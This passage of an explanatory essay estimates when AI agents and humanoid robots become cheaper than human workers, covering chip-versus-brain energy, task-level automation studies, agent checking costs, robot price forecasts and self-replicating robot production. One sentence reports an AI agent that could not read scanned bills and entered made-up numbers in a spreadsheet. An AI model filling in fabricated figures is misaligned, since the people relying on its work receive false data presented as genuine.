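| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years for each | Yearly fall in cost | Years to close | Date |
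|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and brain, Christiano's gap and pace | 5 | 5 | 37% | 25 | 2051 |
| Chip and brain, B200 gap, pace of memory prices | 4.2 | 14 | 15% | 59 | 2085 |
| Panel and leaf, Christiano's gap and pace | 6 | 27 | 8% | 162 | 2188 |
| Panel and leaf, revised gap, module prices 1956–2013 | 5 | 17 | 13% | 85 | 2111 |
| Invented slow technology | 6 | 45 | 5% | 270 | 2296 |

The second row is included because high-bandwidth memory accounts for $2,900 of the B200's $6,400 manufacturing cost. According to a comment on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the price of ordinary computer memory has fallen since 2010 at a rate of a factor of ten in about 14 years. If the cost of memory keeps falling more slowly than the cost of calculation, the overall cost of chips will eventually fall at close to the same rate as memory.

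The 27-year pace in the third row comes from Christiano's rough estimate that panels cost about 100 times as much in the 1960s as in 2018. Recorded prices fell faster. Using that faster pace and the revised gap brings the date forward by 77 years.

The 45-year pace in the last row is hypothetical. It shows that a date near 2300 would require a millionfold gap and costs that fall by only 5% a year. Brooks's 2300 is a date for human-level capability and did not come from such a calculation. At this pace, an error of one order of magnitude in the gap moves the date by 45 years, and any long extrapolation accumulates further errors.

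The arithmetic also gives a date even if the gap is irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten imagines a Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that spaceships will arrive when ships are as big as the Moon. If ships were 200 metres long in 1858 and their length doubles every 18 years, they will reach the scientist's estimate of the Moon's diameter, 350 kilometres (far too low), in 2052.

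Matching an organ's manufacturing energy is an odd target for similar reasons. At five cents a kWh, a brain's 2 kWh of manufacturing energy is worth 10 cents, so a chip that matched a brain's computing would have to cost 10 cents to make. Ten square metres of solar panels would have to cost about half a cent. They weigh at least 18 kilograms, and Christiano estimates that even simple materials take about 1 kWh per kilogram to make, so the energy for the materials alone would cost more than 100 times that. Solar power has become cheap even though panels like today's will never meet this target.

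### Why machines can be cheaper without matching organs

The dates in the table are not forecasts of when a machine will cost the same as a worker, because employers pay for work, and the energy in a worker's tissue has almost no effect on the price of that work.

The energy to run a machine is also a small part of its cost. Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026) gives a rental price of $10.17 an hour for a B200 in November 2026. Electricity at 15 cents a kWh would account for about 15 cents of that, or 1.5%. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts and cost $3 an hour to power, much less than the $46.89 an hour that an average American worker costs. High energy use is a more serious disadvantage for a machine that carries its own energy, since it must stop to recharge or carry a heavier battery.

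The comparison is therefore of limited use even for forecasting AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, it informed the tenfold allowance Cotra made for machines needing more computation than a brain. But Christiano measured energy and manufacturing costs, and a chip can use ten times as much energy per calculation while needing no more calculations than a brain. Cotra describes the allowance as a judgement about how sophisticated AI designs were in 2020, which seems a better basis.

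### What it costs to raise a body

By Christiano's method, building the tissue of a 70-kilogram adult takes about 70 kWh, or 1 kWh per kilogram, worth $3.50. Raising a person takes far more energy, because a child also has to eat for 18 years. At an average of 80 watts, that takes about 12,600 kWh of food, or 180 times the energy needed to build the adult body.

Food is only part of the cost of raising a child. The capital-charge method used for robots and tractors gives a rough estimate of the full cost. If a child costs $4 a day for 18 years, which is the bare subsistence budget for an adult in a rich country at 2011 prices, the spending plus 5% interest adds up to about $41,000 by the time the child starts work. Spread over 40 years of 2,000 working hours at the same interest rate, that comes to $1.20 an hour.

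Care costs much more. One hour of care a day at $17.21, the hourly cost of part-time workers in leisure and hospitality, would add $5.15 for each hour the child later works. That brings the total to $6.35 an hour before any schooling, and most children need far more than an hour of care a day. Parents and taxpayers pay these costs, so employers don't pay them directly, but a full comparison of machine and living bodies has to include them.

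These costs affect future workers more than present ones. Existing workers, like farm horses in the 1920s, could compete with machines at wages too low to pay for raising the next generation.

Every person has to learn to read individually, while copies of an AI system can share the cost of a single training run. Burden and colleagues similarly argue that many robots can practise running at once, in simulation or in the real world, and share what they learn, whereas an improvement that evolves in cockroaches isn't passed on to cheetahs.

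### Self-repair and reproduction

A living body also maintains itself. Animals can recover from broken bones, and many lizards and insects can keep going after losing a limb. Damage to a robot's limb sharply reduces its performance. The energy for routine repairs to a body comes from food, which costs a little under a dollar a day in the subsistence budget. A robot that lasts five years would need replacing seven times during a 40-year career. At a constant $60,000 each, the eight robots would cost $480,000, although later ones would probably be cheaper.

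However, self-repair limits how animals can be built. Burden and colleagues note that animals have to grow from a single cell and carry everything they need to repair themselves and reproduce. Engineers can ignore these constraints, which helps explain why robots, unlike horses, can have carbon-fibre legs.

Organisms reproduce themselves, so no one has to pay for a factory to make them. A water plant that doubles every half day can grow a thousandfold in five days, given enough light, space and nutrients. If the owner of a solar farm sold its electricity at five cents per kWh and spent all the income on more modules at the 2023 price, the farm would double in about two years and take about 20 years to grow a thousandfold, even with free land and installation. Machines would gain some of this advantage if robots could build robots.

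It takes about 18 years to raise a human worker. In estimating the B200's cost, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will ship 4.5–5 million chips from the same family. Once a machine can do a job at lower cost than a worker, manufacturers could therefore increase the supply of machines far faster than the supply of workers could grow.

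## Task-by-task comparisons of AI costs with wages

Because employers pay for finished work, some economists start from a list of tasks. For each task, they ask whether a machine could do it well enough and at a lower cost than the worker who does it now. They then calculate the share of today's wages that machines could undercut. Turning that share into a forecast requires an assumption about how fast costs will fall.

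### Computer vision in 2024

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied this method to computer vision, software that interprets images. Most earlier studies had counted a task as "exposed" to AI if software might be able to do it, regardless of cost.

Svanberg and colleagues started with almost 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. They picked out 420 that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for damage. People familiar with the work told them how accurate a worker has to be, and they estimated what an equally accurate system would cost over five years:

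> engineering + data and training + (hours of work replaced × computing cost per hour)

They estimate that a system costs $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $2.9 million over five years at 5% interest. Running the system costs at most 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. Almost all of the cost is therefore fixed, so whether automation saves money depends on how much work the owner has for the system.

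Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. That time is worth $14,400 a year, or about $65,000 over five years. At the same wages, a bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering costs. They call this break-even point the minimum viable scale.

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Individual firms could save money by automating tasks that made up only 23% of that pay. Even a company as large as Walmart would find 15% of its vision tasks unprofitable to automate. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share of pay for tasks worth automating rose from 23% to 49%. It rose to 88% if one system could do each task for the whole economy. The cost estimates are less certain for the roughly 40% of tasks that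 needed more than 95% accuracy, because the data behind the estimates did not cover accuracy that high.

The dates depended on how fast the total cost of a vision system fell. If it halved every year, by 2026 firms could profitably automate tasks that account for half of the wages paid for vision work, but if it fell by 10% a year, that share would still be below half in 2042. Svanberg and colleagues expected computing to get 22% cheaper each year but thought engineering and data costs were harder to predict.

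The cost of using general-purpose AI has since fallen faster than in any of these scenarios. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tests AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, on 690 office tasks. A 2026 model, Qwen3.5, does better than the best model of 2024 at about a hundredth of the cost. But the fall is mostly in running costs, which were already small in the vision study. The larger change is that a firm using a general model doesn't have to build its own system, which puts it closer to the 88% case than to the 23% case. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon in vision, because many firms' images are private and many tasks aren't captured on camera. They expected language skills to transfer more easily.

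The same research group has since revised its method to let AI do part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to automate part of a task and have a person finish it. They find that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation, and much more if firms share systems. The drop from 23% to 11% does not show that automation has become less attractive, because the two models differ too much.

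### What agents cost per task

AI agents looked much cheaper than paid workers in the first comparisons of the two. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 freelancers and ran four agents on the same 16 tasks. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents with cost data. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent that could not read scanned bills entered made-up numbers in a spreadsheet.

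The gap is smaller in harder work. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), two versions of an AI agent that looks for security holes cost $18.21 and $59 an hour. The average American professional in this field earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. The cheaper version found about as many holes as the expensive one, so it had a cost advantage, although the agent's costs include only AI model fees and not any human checking.

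*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives the clearest estimate of how much checking adds to the cost of using AI. The researchers collected tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations and had experts compare the work of AI models and professionals without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks they analysed, a professional took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361. Checking a model's work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

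The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than the professional. A figure below 1 means using the model cost more. In the "one attempt" column, an expert checks the model's work, and a professional does the task from scratch if the model's version isn't better than the human one. In the last column, the model repeats the task until its version is better, and an expert checks every attempt.

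| Model | Beat the professional | Model fees only | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had the lowest fees but was the only model whose total cost exceeded the professional's. GPT-5's fees were about 76 cents a task, so making it free would have barely reduced the total. Checking cost $86 a task, so even a model that always won would still cost about a quarter as much as the professional.

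These estimates are probably too harsh on the models, because they count ties and usable but inferior work as failures and leave out the cost of checking the professional's work. But they also leave out the damage from serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

The success rates are also out of date. The best agent completed 43% of the simpler tasks in *WorkBench Revisited* in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. If a model with GPT-5's fees did better than the professional on 90% of GDPval tasks, trying it once on each task would cut the cost of the work to about a third.

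### A worked example: a $60 task

Suppose a person does a task for $60. An agent charges $2 per attempt, succeeds half the time and produces work that costs $10 to check. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected cost is:

> price per attempt + checking + (1 − success rate) × cost of the person

This gives $2 + $10 + 0.5 × $60, or $42. The agent saves money if its success rate is higher than the combined cost of the agent and the checking, divided by the cost of the person. Here that threshold is $12 ÷ $60, or 20%.

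| Agent | Price per attempt | Success rate | Checking | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $2 | 50% | $10 | $42 |
| Free agent | $0 | 50% | $10 | $40 |
| Cheap, unreliable agent | $0.20 | 10% | $10 | $64.20 |
| Expensive, reliable agent | $10 | 90% | $10 | $26 |
| Work that is hard to check | $2 | 50% | $30 | $62 |

The reliable agent's price is 50 times the unreliable one's, but using it cuts the total cost by more than half. Missed errors can matter even more. If the checker in the base case overlooks one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $600 to fix, the expected cost rises from $42 to $69.

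### Retries and checking

An agent that completes 50% of tasks on its first attempt will usually complete fewer than 75% in two, because the tasks it fails first time are mostly the harder ones. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, studied repeated runs of one coding agent on 500 software problems. The agent solved 59.7% with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four, whereas four independent attempts at the first-attempt success rate would have solved 97%. The cost per solved problem rose from $0.70 to $1.32, and each extra problem solved on the fourth attempt cost about $10.

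In Huang's figures, a second attempt solved about 16% of the problems that the first had not. In the $60 example, a second attempt would therefore save an average of $9.60 of the person's work but cost $12, so the person should take over after one failure. If automatic tests could check the result for free, the second attempt would cost only $2 and be worth making. This is one reason agents became economical early in programming, where tests are common.

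Failed runs can also use more computing than successful ones. In one set of software runs in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run took in 181,806 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), compared with 81,510 for the median successful run.

People don't have to check every result if they know which ones are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on audits of hospital records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, so an employer who compared the two on accuracy alone would miss a large difference in labour costs.

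Checking may become the larger expense as agents take on longer tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a future in which automation keeps getting cheaper while checking gets more expensive, because experts are scarce and mistakes take longer to show up. Employers would be tempted to skip the check. In the base case above, skipping it would cut the cost of a task from $42 to $2, because nobody would find and redo the failures, but half the delivered work would be wrong.

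### Why bills can rise as computing gets cheaper

An AI agent can become more competitive with human workers even as its cost per task rises. That cost is the price of computing multiplied by the amount the agent uses. If the price falls by 80% but a new agent uses ten times as much computing per task, the cost per task doubles. But if the new agent's tasks would take a person four times as long as the old ones, the cost per human-equivalent hour halves.

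The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is rising. He calculated hourly costs from a chart of software tasks, dividing each agent's cost by the time a person would need for the same work. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord's sample was small, and he suspected that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models.

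Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Part of this drop may come from small models that do better on tests than in real work. Ord's and Epoch AI's claims can both be true, because Ord compared models that were the best available at release, while Epoch AI tracked the cost of a fixed level of performance.

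Epoch AI's measure is more useful for estimating the date of cost parity on a particular task. At the limit Ord examined, o3 failed half the time, so each hour of successful work cost about $700, almost six times the engineer's rate. If costs fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates, that gap would close in 9 to 13 months, so high initial costs would delay parity until about a year after an agent could first do the work, not counting the cost of checking it.

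An agent can also be cheaper than people at the start of a project and more expensive later. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested this on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human labour had cost roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 on agent runs and estimated that the agents were better value than people only for the first $0 to $3,000 spent, depending on the model. Computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper AI models alone would not have reduced the total much.

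### From tasks to occupations

Cost parity on a task doesn't always let an employer cut the wage bill. The bakery's ingredient checks take the equivalent of 30% of one baker's time, but that time is spread over five people. The owner saves money only by cutting someone's hours or giving the bakers other useful work.

An occupation can also survive after most of its jobs have gone. O*NET lists an average of about 18 tasks per occupation. If machines became cheaper than people at 17 of 18 equally long tasks, employers would need only one worker in 18 to do the remaining task, unless demand for the work grew. Machines would still not have reached cost parity on the whole occupation.

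Tests of separate tasks also leave out much of what people do at work. GDPval gives models complete instructions and excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or on extensive unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions and left out context, GPT-5 did worse. In a real job, someone has to supply that context, and their time is part of the agent's cost.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, cover a much wider range of work. They collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output from people with experience in the relevant jobs. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the share of output that was at least minimally acceptable without edits rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 65% in late 2025. If progress continues at that pace, they expect success rates of 80–95% on most text-based tasks by 2029.

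That forecast is about capability and doesn't directly estimate cost. In the $60 example, those success rates would reduce the expected cost to between $15 and $24, most of it for checking and redoing work. Mertens and colleagues also included only tasks on which they expected a language model to save at least 10% of a worker's time, which rules out most physical work. Their success rates therefore don't measure the share of jobs that AI could do.

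## Humanoid robots: forecasts of cost per hour

Studies of office tasks leave out most physical work. More than 50 companies are trying to automate that work with humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can use workplaces designed for people. Banks, consultancies and market researchers have forecast what these robots will cost to buy and run, and some of the forecasts are for only a few years from now.

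### The main forecasts

Most of these forecasters earn money from companies or investors interested in robots. Bank of America is one of them, and Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026) summarises the bank's forecast of parts costs. The investment bank William Blair wrote its forecast for investors. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) urges manufacturers, whom the consultancy advises, to enter the market early. IDTechEx's *Humanoid Robots Show ROI, but Success Depends on Effective Output* (2026) advertises a longer report that the firm sells. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) comes from a think tank that doesn't sell robots but has built its reputation on predicting rapid disruption.

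| Forecaster | Cost of one robot | Cost per hour of use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Parts for a Chinese-made robot fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 | no figure | 2030 |
| IDTechEx | Average price falls from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 | under $5 with heavy use | about 2030 |
| William Blair | Falls from $100,000 to $20,000–30,000 | under $10 | early 2030s |
| Roland Berger | $20,000–30,000 | about $2 | 2035 |
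| RethinkX | Eventually far below $10,000 | under $1, then under 10 cents | before 2035, before 2045 |

William Blair and Roland Berger expect the same purchase price, but their forecasts of hourly cost differ by up to a factor of five. Most of that difference must therefore come from how many hours the robot works and its owner's other costs. If a $25,000 robot works 20,000 hours over its lifetime, the purchase price alone comes to $1.25 an hour. Roland Berger's forecast of $2 an hour would then leave 75 cents for maintenance, electricity and supervision. Even if all of that went on supervision, one person earning $30 an hour would have to look after 40 robots.

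RethinkX calculates that a $10,000 robot working 22 hours a day for five years would work about 40,000 hours, so its purchase price comes to 25 cents an hour. That working day is optimistic, because current robots run for two to eight hours on a charge, according to Roland Berger, and fast charging takes 30 to 60 minutes and shortens the battery's life. With an hour for each charge, a robot could work 16 to 21 hours a day, not counting time for repairs. Even with free electricity and maintenance, a robot that worked the same 40,000 hours would have to cost less than about $4,000 to get below 10 cents an hour.

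IDTechEx also estimates that a heavily used robot bought in 2026 could pay for itself in about six months. If IDTechEx's average price falls at a steady rate, a robot costs about $79,000 in 2026 and would have to save $157,000 a year to meet that estimate. An average American employee costs that much for about 3,350 hours of work. A robot with 40% of a person's output would have to work 23 hours a day, every day, even if it cost nothing to run. A much cheaper robot could pay for itself sooner, but a six-month payback looks unrealistic for most buyers.

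Bank of America's forecast for the cost of parts looks more cautious. The bank expects shipments to rise from 90,000 robots in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If manufacturers had built about 20,000 before 2026, total production would double about seven times by the end of 2030. Halving the cost of parts over that period means a fall of about 10% per doubling, less than half the 23% for solar modules.

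The number of shipments is much less certain. In April 2025, RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) forecast shipments of just over 40,000 worldwide in 2032. Gunn (2026), in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*, reports that the bank expects the United States alone to produce 300,000–400,000 in 2030. If total production doubled only three times by then, and the cost of parts fell 10% with each doubling, the parts for a Chinese robot would cost about $25,500.

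Rodney Brooks doubts that robots will get cheaper as computers did, because a machine that lifts real loads cannot keep shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow a fourfold cut in price. But that would bring a $100,000 robot down to $25,000, the middle of William Blair's range. Brooks disagrees with these forecasters mainly about what a robot at that price will be able to do.

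### Prices and deployments in 2026

Some humanoids already cost less than the forecasts require. Lichtenberg gives a price of $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized robot from the Chinese company Unitree, while RethinkX puts it at around $16,000. The start-up 1X sells a household robot, NEO, for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month. Western companies, however, spend $90,000–100,000 to build each pilot robot.

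RethinkX also reports that one manufacturer's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. The drop may exaggerate how much cheaper robots have become, since the average also falls when a company sells more small models. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where participants have nothing to sell, the crowd gives a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*).

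Rental rates are a better guide to the cost of labour. RethinkX puts them at roughly $10 to $30 an hour. For a robot with 40% of a person's output, that comes to $25 to $75 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $46.89 for the average American worker. Robots at the cheaper end could therefore already cost less than some workers for tasks the robots can do reliably. However, a robot with a low rent may still depend on human labour. Deccan Herald reports that 1X's NEO has limited autonomy and that company employees will sometimes control it remotely while teaching it new tasks.

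Few humanoids do regular paid work. Roland Berger estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025, roughly 15,000 of them in China, but puts deployments in the dozens rather than thousands. Agility Robotics' Digit is one of the best-documented examples. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid rental contract. Comparing Digit's cost with a warehouse worker's would also require the number of robots, the hours they worked and how often someone had to help them.

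Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot may do a task well in a demonstration but fail at it in everyday use. Shimel (2026) suggests a stricter test in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, whether customers keep paying for useful work that robots do without hidden human help.

Investment is much weaker evidence. In State of AI Report's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, forecasters explain that they expected investment to tail off because there was very little evidence of successful deployment. It instead roughly doubled in 2025, to about $3 billion, though their doubts about customer adoption may still be right.

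### A $25,000 robot

An example with invented inputs shows what robots must achieve to be cheaper than people. A robot costs $25,000 and works 20,000 hours over five years, or 4,000 hours a year. Maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price each year, and one supervisor at $30 an hour looks after ten robots. By the method used earlier for tractors, with 5% interest, an hour of the robot's time costs:

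- $1.44 for the capital charge
- $0.63 for maintenance
- $3.00 for supervision

The total is $5.07, plus a few cents for electricity. The next table shows the cost per human-equivalent hour, which is this total divided by the robot's output, at this and other purchase prices.

| Purchase price | Same output as a person | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $3 | $6 | $30 |
| $10,000 | $4 | $8 | $38 |
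| $25,000 | $5 | $10 | $51 |
| $100,000 | $11 | $23 | $113 |

A $100,000 robot that does as much work as a person is much cheaper per unit of work than a $10,000 robot that does a tenth as much, because the slower robots need more supervision for the same output. If it takes ten robots to do one person's work and one person to watch them, the employer saves nothing even if the robots are free.

The $25,000 robot matches a $30-an-hour worker on cost once its output reaches 17% of a person's. To match part-time leisure and hospitality workers, at $17.21 an hour, its output must reach 29%. Deloitte put current humanoids at 30–50% of human output, so robots at this price would already be competitive if they could work 4,000 hours a year with so little supervision. With one supervisor for every two robots, a robot with half of a person's output would cost $34 for the work a person does in an hour,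 more than the $30 worker.

AI could eventually take over some of the supervision. Anthropic tested whether its language models could supervise software that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. Earlier models interfered so much that the arm lost most of its ability. With the best recent models, the arm performs almost as well as it does unsupervised, but still slightly worse overall. These models do help with tasks the arm cannot manage alone, where a human supervisor would otherwise have to step in.

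A robot can make up for slow work by working longer hours, but only to a point. According to Deccan Herald, Elon Musk said that Tesla's robot, Optimus, could be five times as productive as a person over a year because it can work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, which is 4.4 times the 2,000 that a full-time employee works. To be five times as productive, Optimus would therefore have to work 14% faster than a person, even if it never stopped to charge.

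### Touch and dexterity

In September 2025, Brooks made the best-known case against near dates in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. This is closer to a cost forecast than his date of 2300 for AGI, because a profitable robot has to be worth its price. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades robots will be able to step into any manual job and do it as well as a person and more cheaply.

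Brooks's argument is mainly about data. Companies such as Tesla and Figure plan to train robots on videos of people using their hands, hoping to repeat the success of AI systems that learned from huge numbers of examples to recognise speech, label images and write text. Brooks replies that engineers in those fields already knew how to record the right information. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

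Video leaves out much of what hands sense. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that detect light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see what she was doing.

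Robot hands also wear out. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers with enough strength, toughness and working life for industrial use. Roland Berger is far more optimistic about robots overall but says advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use. In the $25,000 example, the $2,500 maintenance budget would have to pay for new hands every year as well as all other repairs.

Like the other forecasters, Brooks has a commercial interest. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have questioned its plans because they expect humanoids to take over most jobs within two years. That interest is a reason to check his evidence, but the experiments on touch don't depend on it.

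Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Deccan Herald that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. This is a strong reply on cost, because moving totes takes little finger control. Digit could therefore reach cost parity in some warehouses even if Brooks is right about sewing or nursing. But accepting this argument means giving up the idea that one robot will soon do every manual job, which is the main reason to expect the enormous markets in some of these forecasts.

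Readers of Brooks's essay raised two other objections. One pointed out that language models became fluent without any experience of the things words refer to, which many experts had thought impossible, so robots might likewise learn dexterity without touch. The argument is reasonable, and Brooks admits that language models surprised him. However, developers could train those models on vast amounts of text from the internet, and robot makers have nothing similar for skilled hand movements. Another reader asked whether a robot at a third of human speed could still be useful if it worked day and night. In the $25,000 example, that robot would cost about $15 per human-equivalent hour, so it would be useful if it could do the task. Brooks replied that his concern was whether robots trained without touch could learn such tasks at all.

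Companies could also add touch sensors, which Brooks doesn't oppose. He describes a promising device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and guides its fingers while sensors record what the robot touches. His ten-year estimate is for how long it takes to turn such experiments into profitable products. Recent progress in AI is a reason to think it could happen faster, but better models alone would not supply the missing data or more durable hands.

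Some optimists about robots also give dates in the 2030s for harder work. Roland Berger thinks robots need another five to ten years to cope with open-ended environments. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* quotes Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, an analyst known for aggressive forecasts, as expecting a general-purpose household robot to take about another decade. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular poll of AI experts and superforecasters. The panel's dates for AGI, published in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are not forecasts for robots, because the definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

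### Safety and the cost of fitting robots in

A robot that people cannot safely approach is harder to use in a workplace designed for people. Humanoids balance with powerful motors, and if one falls, its metal legs can swing fast enough to cause serious injury. Brooks advises keeping at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. The apparent safety of small robots may not carry over to larger ones, because doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, and its movements need at least eight times as much energy.

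For now, employers can put robots in a separate area, as they do with many industrial machines. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility, expected that within 24 months, or by late 2027, a humanoid would be able to work safely outside such an area. Brooks was unconvinced. Separation weakens the case for a human shape, because an employer who has to build a special area could often buy a simpler machine to work there.

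Fitting robots into a business can cost more than buying them. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, finds that companies often have to redesign their workflows, train staff and install supporting equipment, and that beyond pilot projects these costs often outweigh the short-term benefits. If such changes cost $50,000 for each $25,000 robot, they would add $2.89 to every hour of use, twice the capital charge for the robot. The management scholar Peter Cappelli has warned that panic about robots taking jobs is premature, according to Lichtenberg.

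Manufacturers often run early humanoid pilots to gain experience rather than to save money, and robot makers use them to collect training data. Roland Berger notes that ordinary automated vehicles and robot arms can already do many of the simple tasks that companies give to humanoids. A growing number of pilots is therefore weak evidence that humanoids have reached cost parity.

Interest in humanoid robots is still high. FutureFive New Zealand reports that 69% of automation decision-makers in a 2025 Forrester survey were adopting them or planning to. That figure includes firms that only plan to buy robots, so it doesn't show how many buyers have found them worth the money.

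### Robots that build robots

RethinkX's lowest prices depend on robots doing the work of making robots, from mining the materials to final assembly. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider how fast production could then grow. They describe three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** AI systems plan the work and tell people how to do it, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
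2. **Robots replace human workers.** Robot factories build more robots and more factories. With roughly today's physical technology, the whole system could double about once a year.
3. **Tiny machines build almost anything.** Machines on the scale of molecules or cells could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

These growth rates have no calendar dates. The second stage begins only once AI can do the thinking and robots can do the manual work, so the rates show how quickly robots could spread after they become cheaper than people, but not when that will happen. Going from 10 million robots to 8 billion, about one per person, takes a little under ten doublings, which is almost ten years at one doubling a year and less than five months at one every two weeks.

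The doubling time depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment can make. If robots, factories, mines and power stations worth $100 billion can produce another $100 billion of the same things in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the stock doubles in a year. If they can produce only $40 billion, doubling takes about two years. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes a later estimate that uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The estimate is again a doubling roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

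Some robot forecasts already involve growth this fast. Bank of America forecasts that shipments will double about every 13 months between 2026 and 2030. JPMorgan's figures imply slower growth after that, with American production doubling about every two and a half years from 2030 to 2035. A small industry can grow quickly by buying parts, power and factory space from a much larger economy, but a robot economy that doubled every year would have to double all of those too.

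Manufacturing and parts supply could slow the early rollout of humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that because robots are physical objects, they cannot spread as quickly as software, even with almost unlimited demand. According to Roland Berger, many parts suppliers are still testing their products and need at least one or two years to reach mass production. They are also reluctant to invest before they have firm orders.

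For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar use fast-breeding organisms as a benchmark. Duckweeds, the fastest-growing water plants, double in a little over a day under ideal conditions, so a physical system can copy itself that quickly from common materials. In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader asks why biology should set an upper limit on speed, since nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for a robot. The benchmark is a weak guide in both directions. Evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, but machines that also had to make steel, motors and computer chips might be much slower than duckweeds, which only have to make more duckweeds from water, air, light and a few nutrients.

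Fast growth could also keep robot labour several times more expensive than these production costs suggest until growth slowed. If robots and their factories can double in a year, an owner can put a robot to work making more robots and earn back roughly its price in that year. Anyone hiring it for other work would have to pay at least as much. For the $25,000 robot working 4,000 hours a year, that is $6.25 an hour instead of the $1.44 capital charge in the example. For RethinkX's $10,000 robot, it is about $1.25 an hour instead of 25 cents.

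## Forecasts of two to four centuries: Robin Hanson's progress survey and Rodney Brooks's 2300

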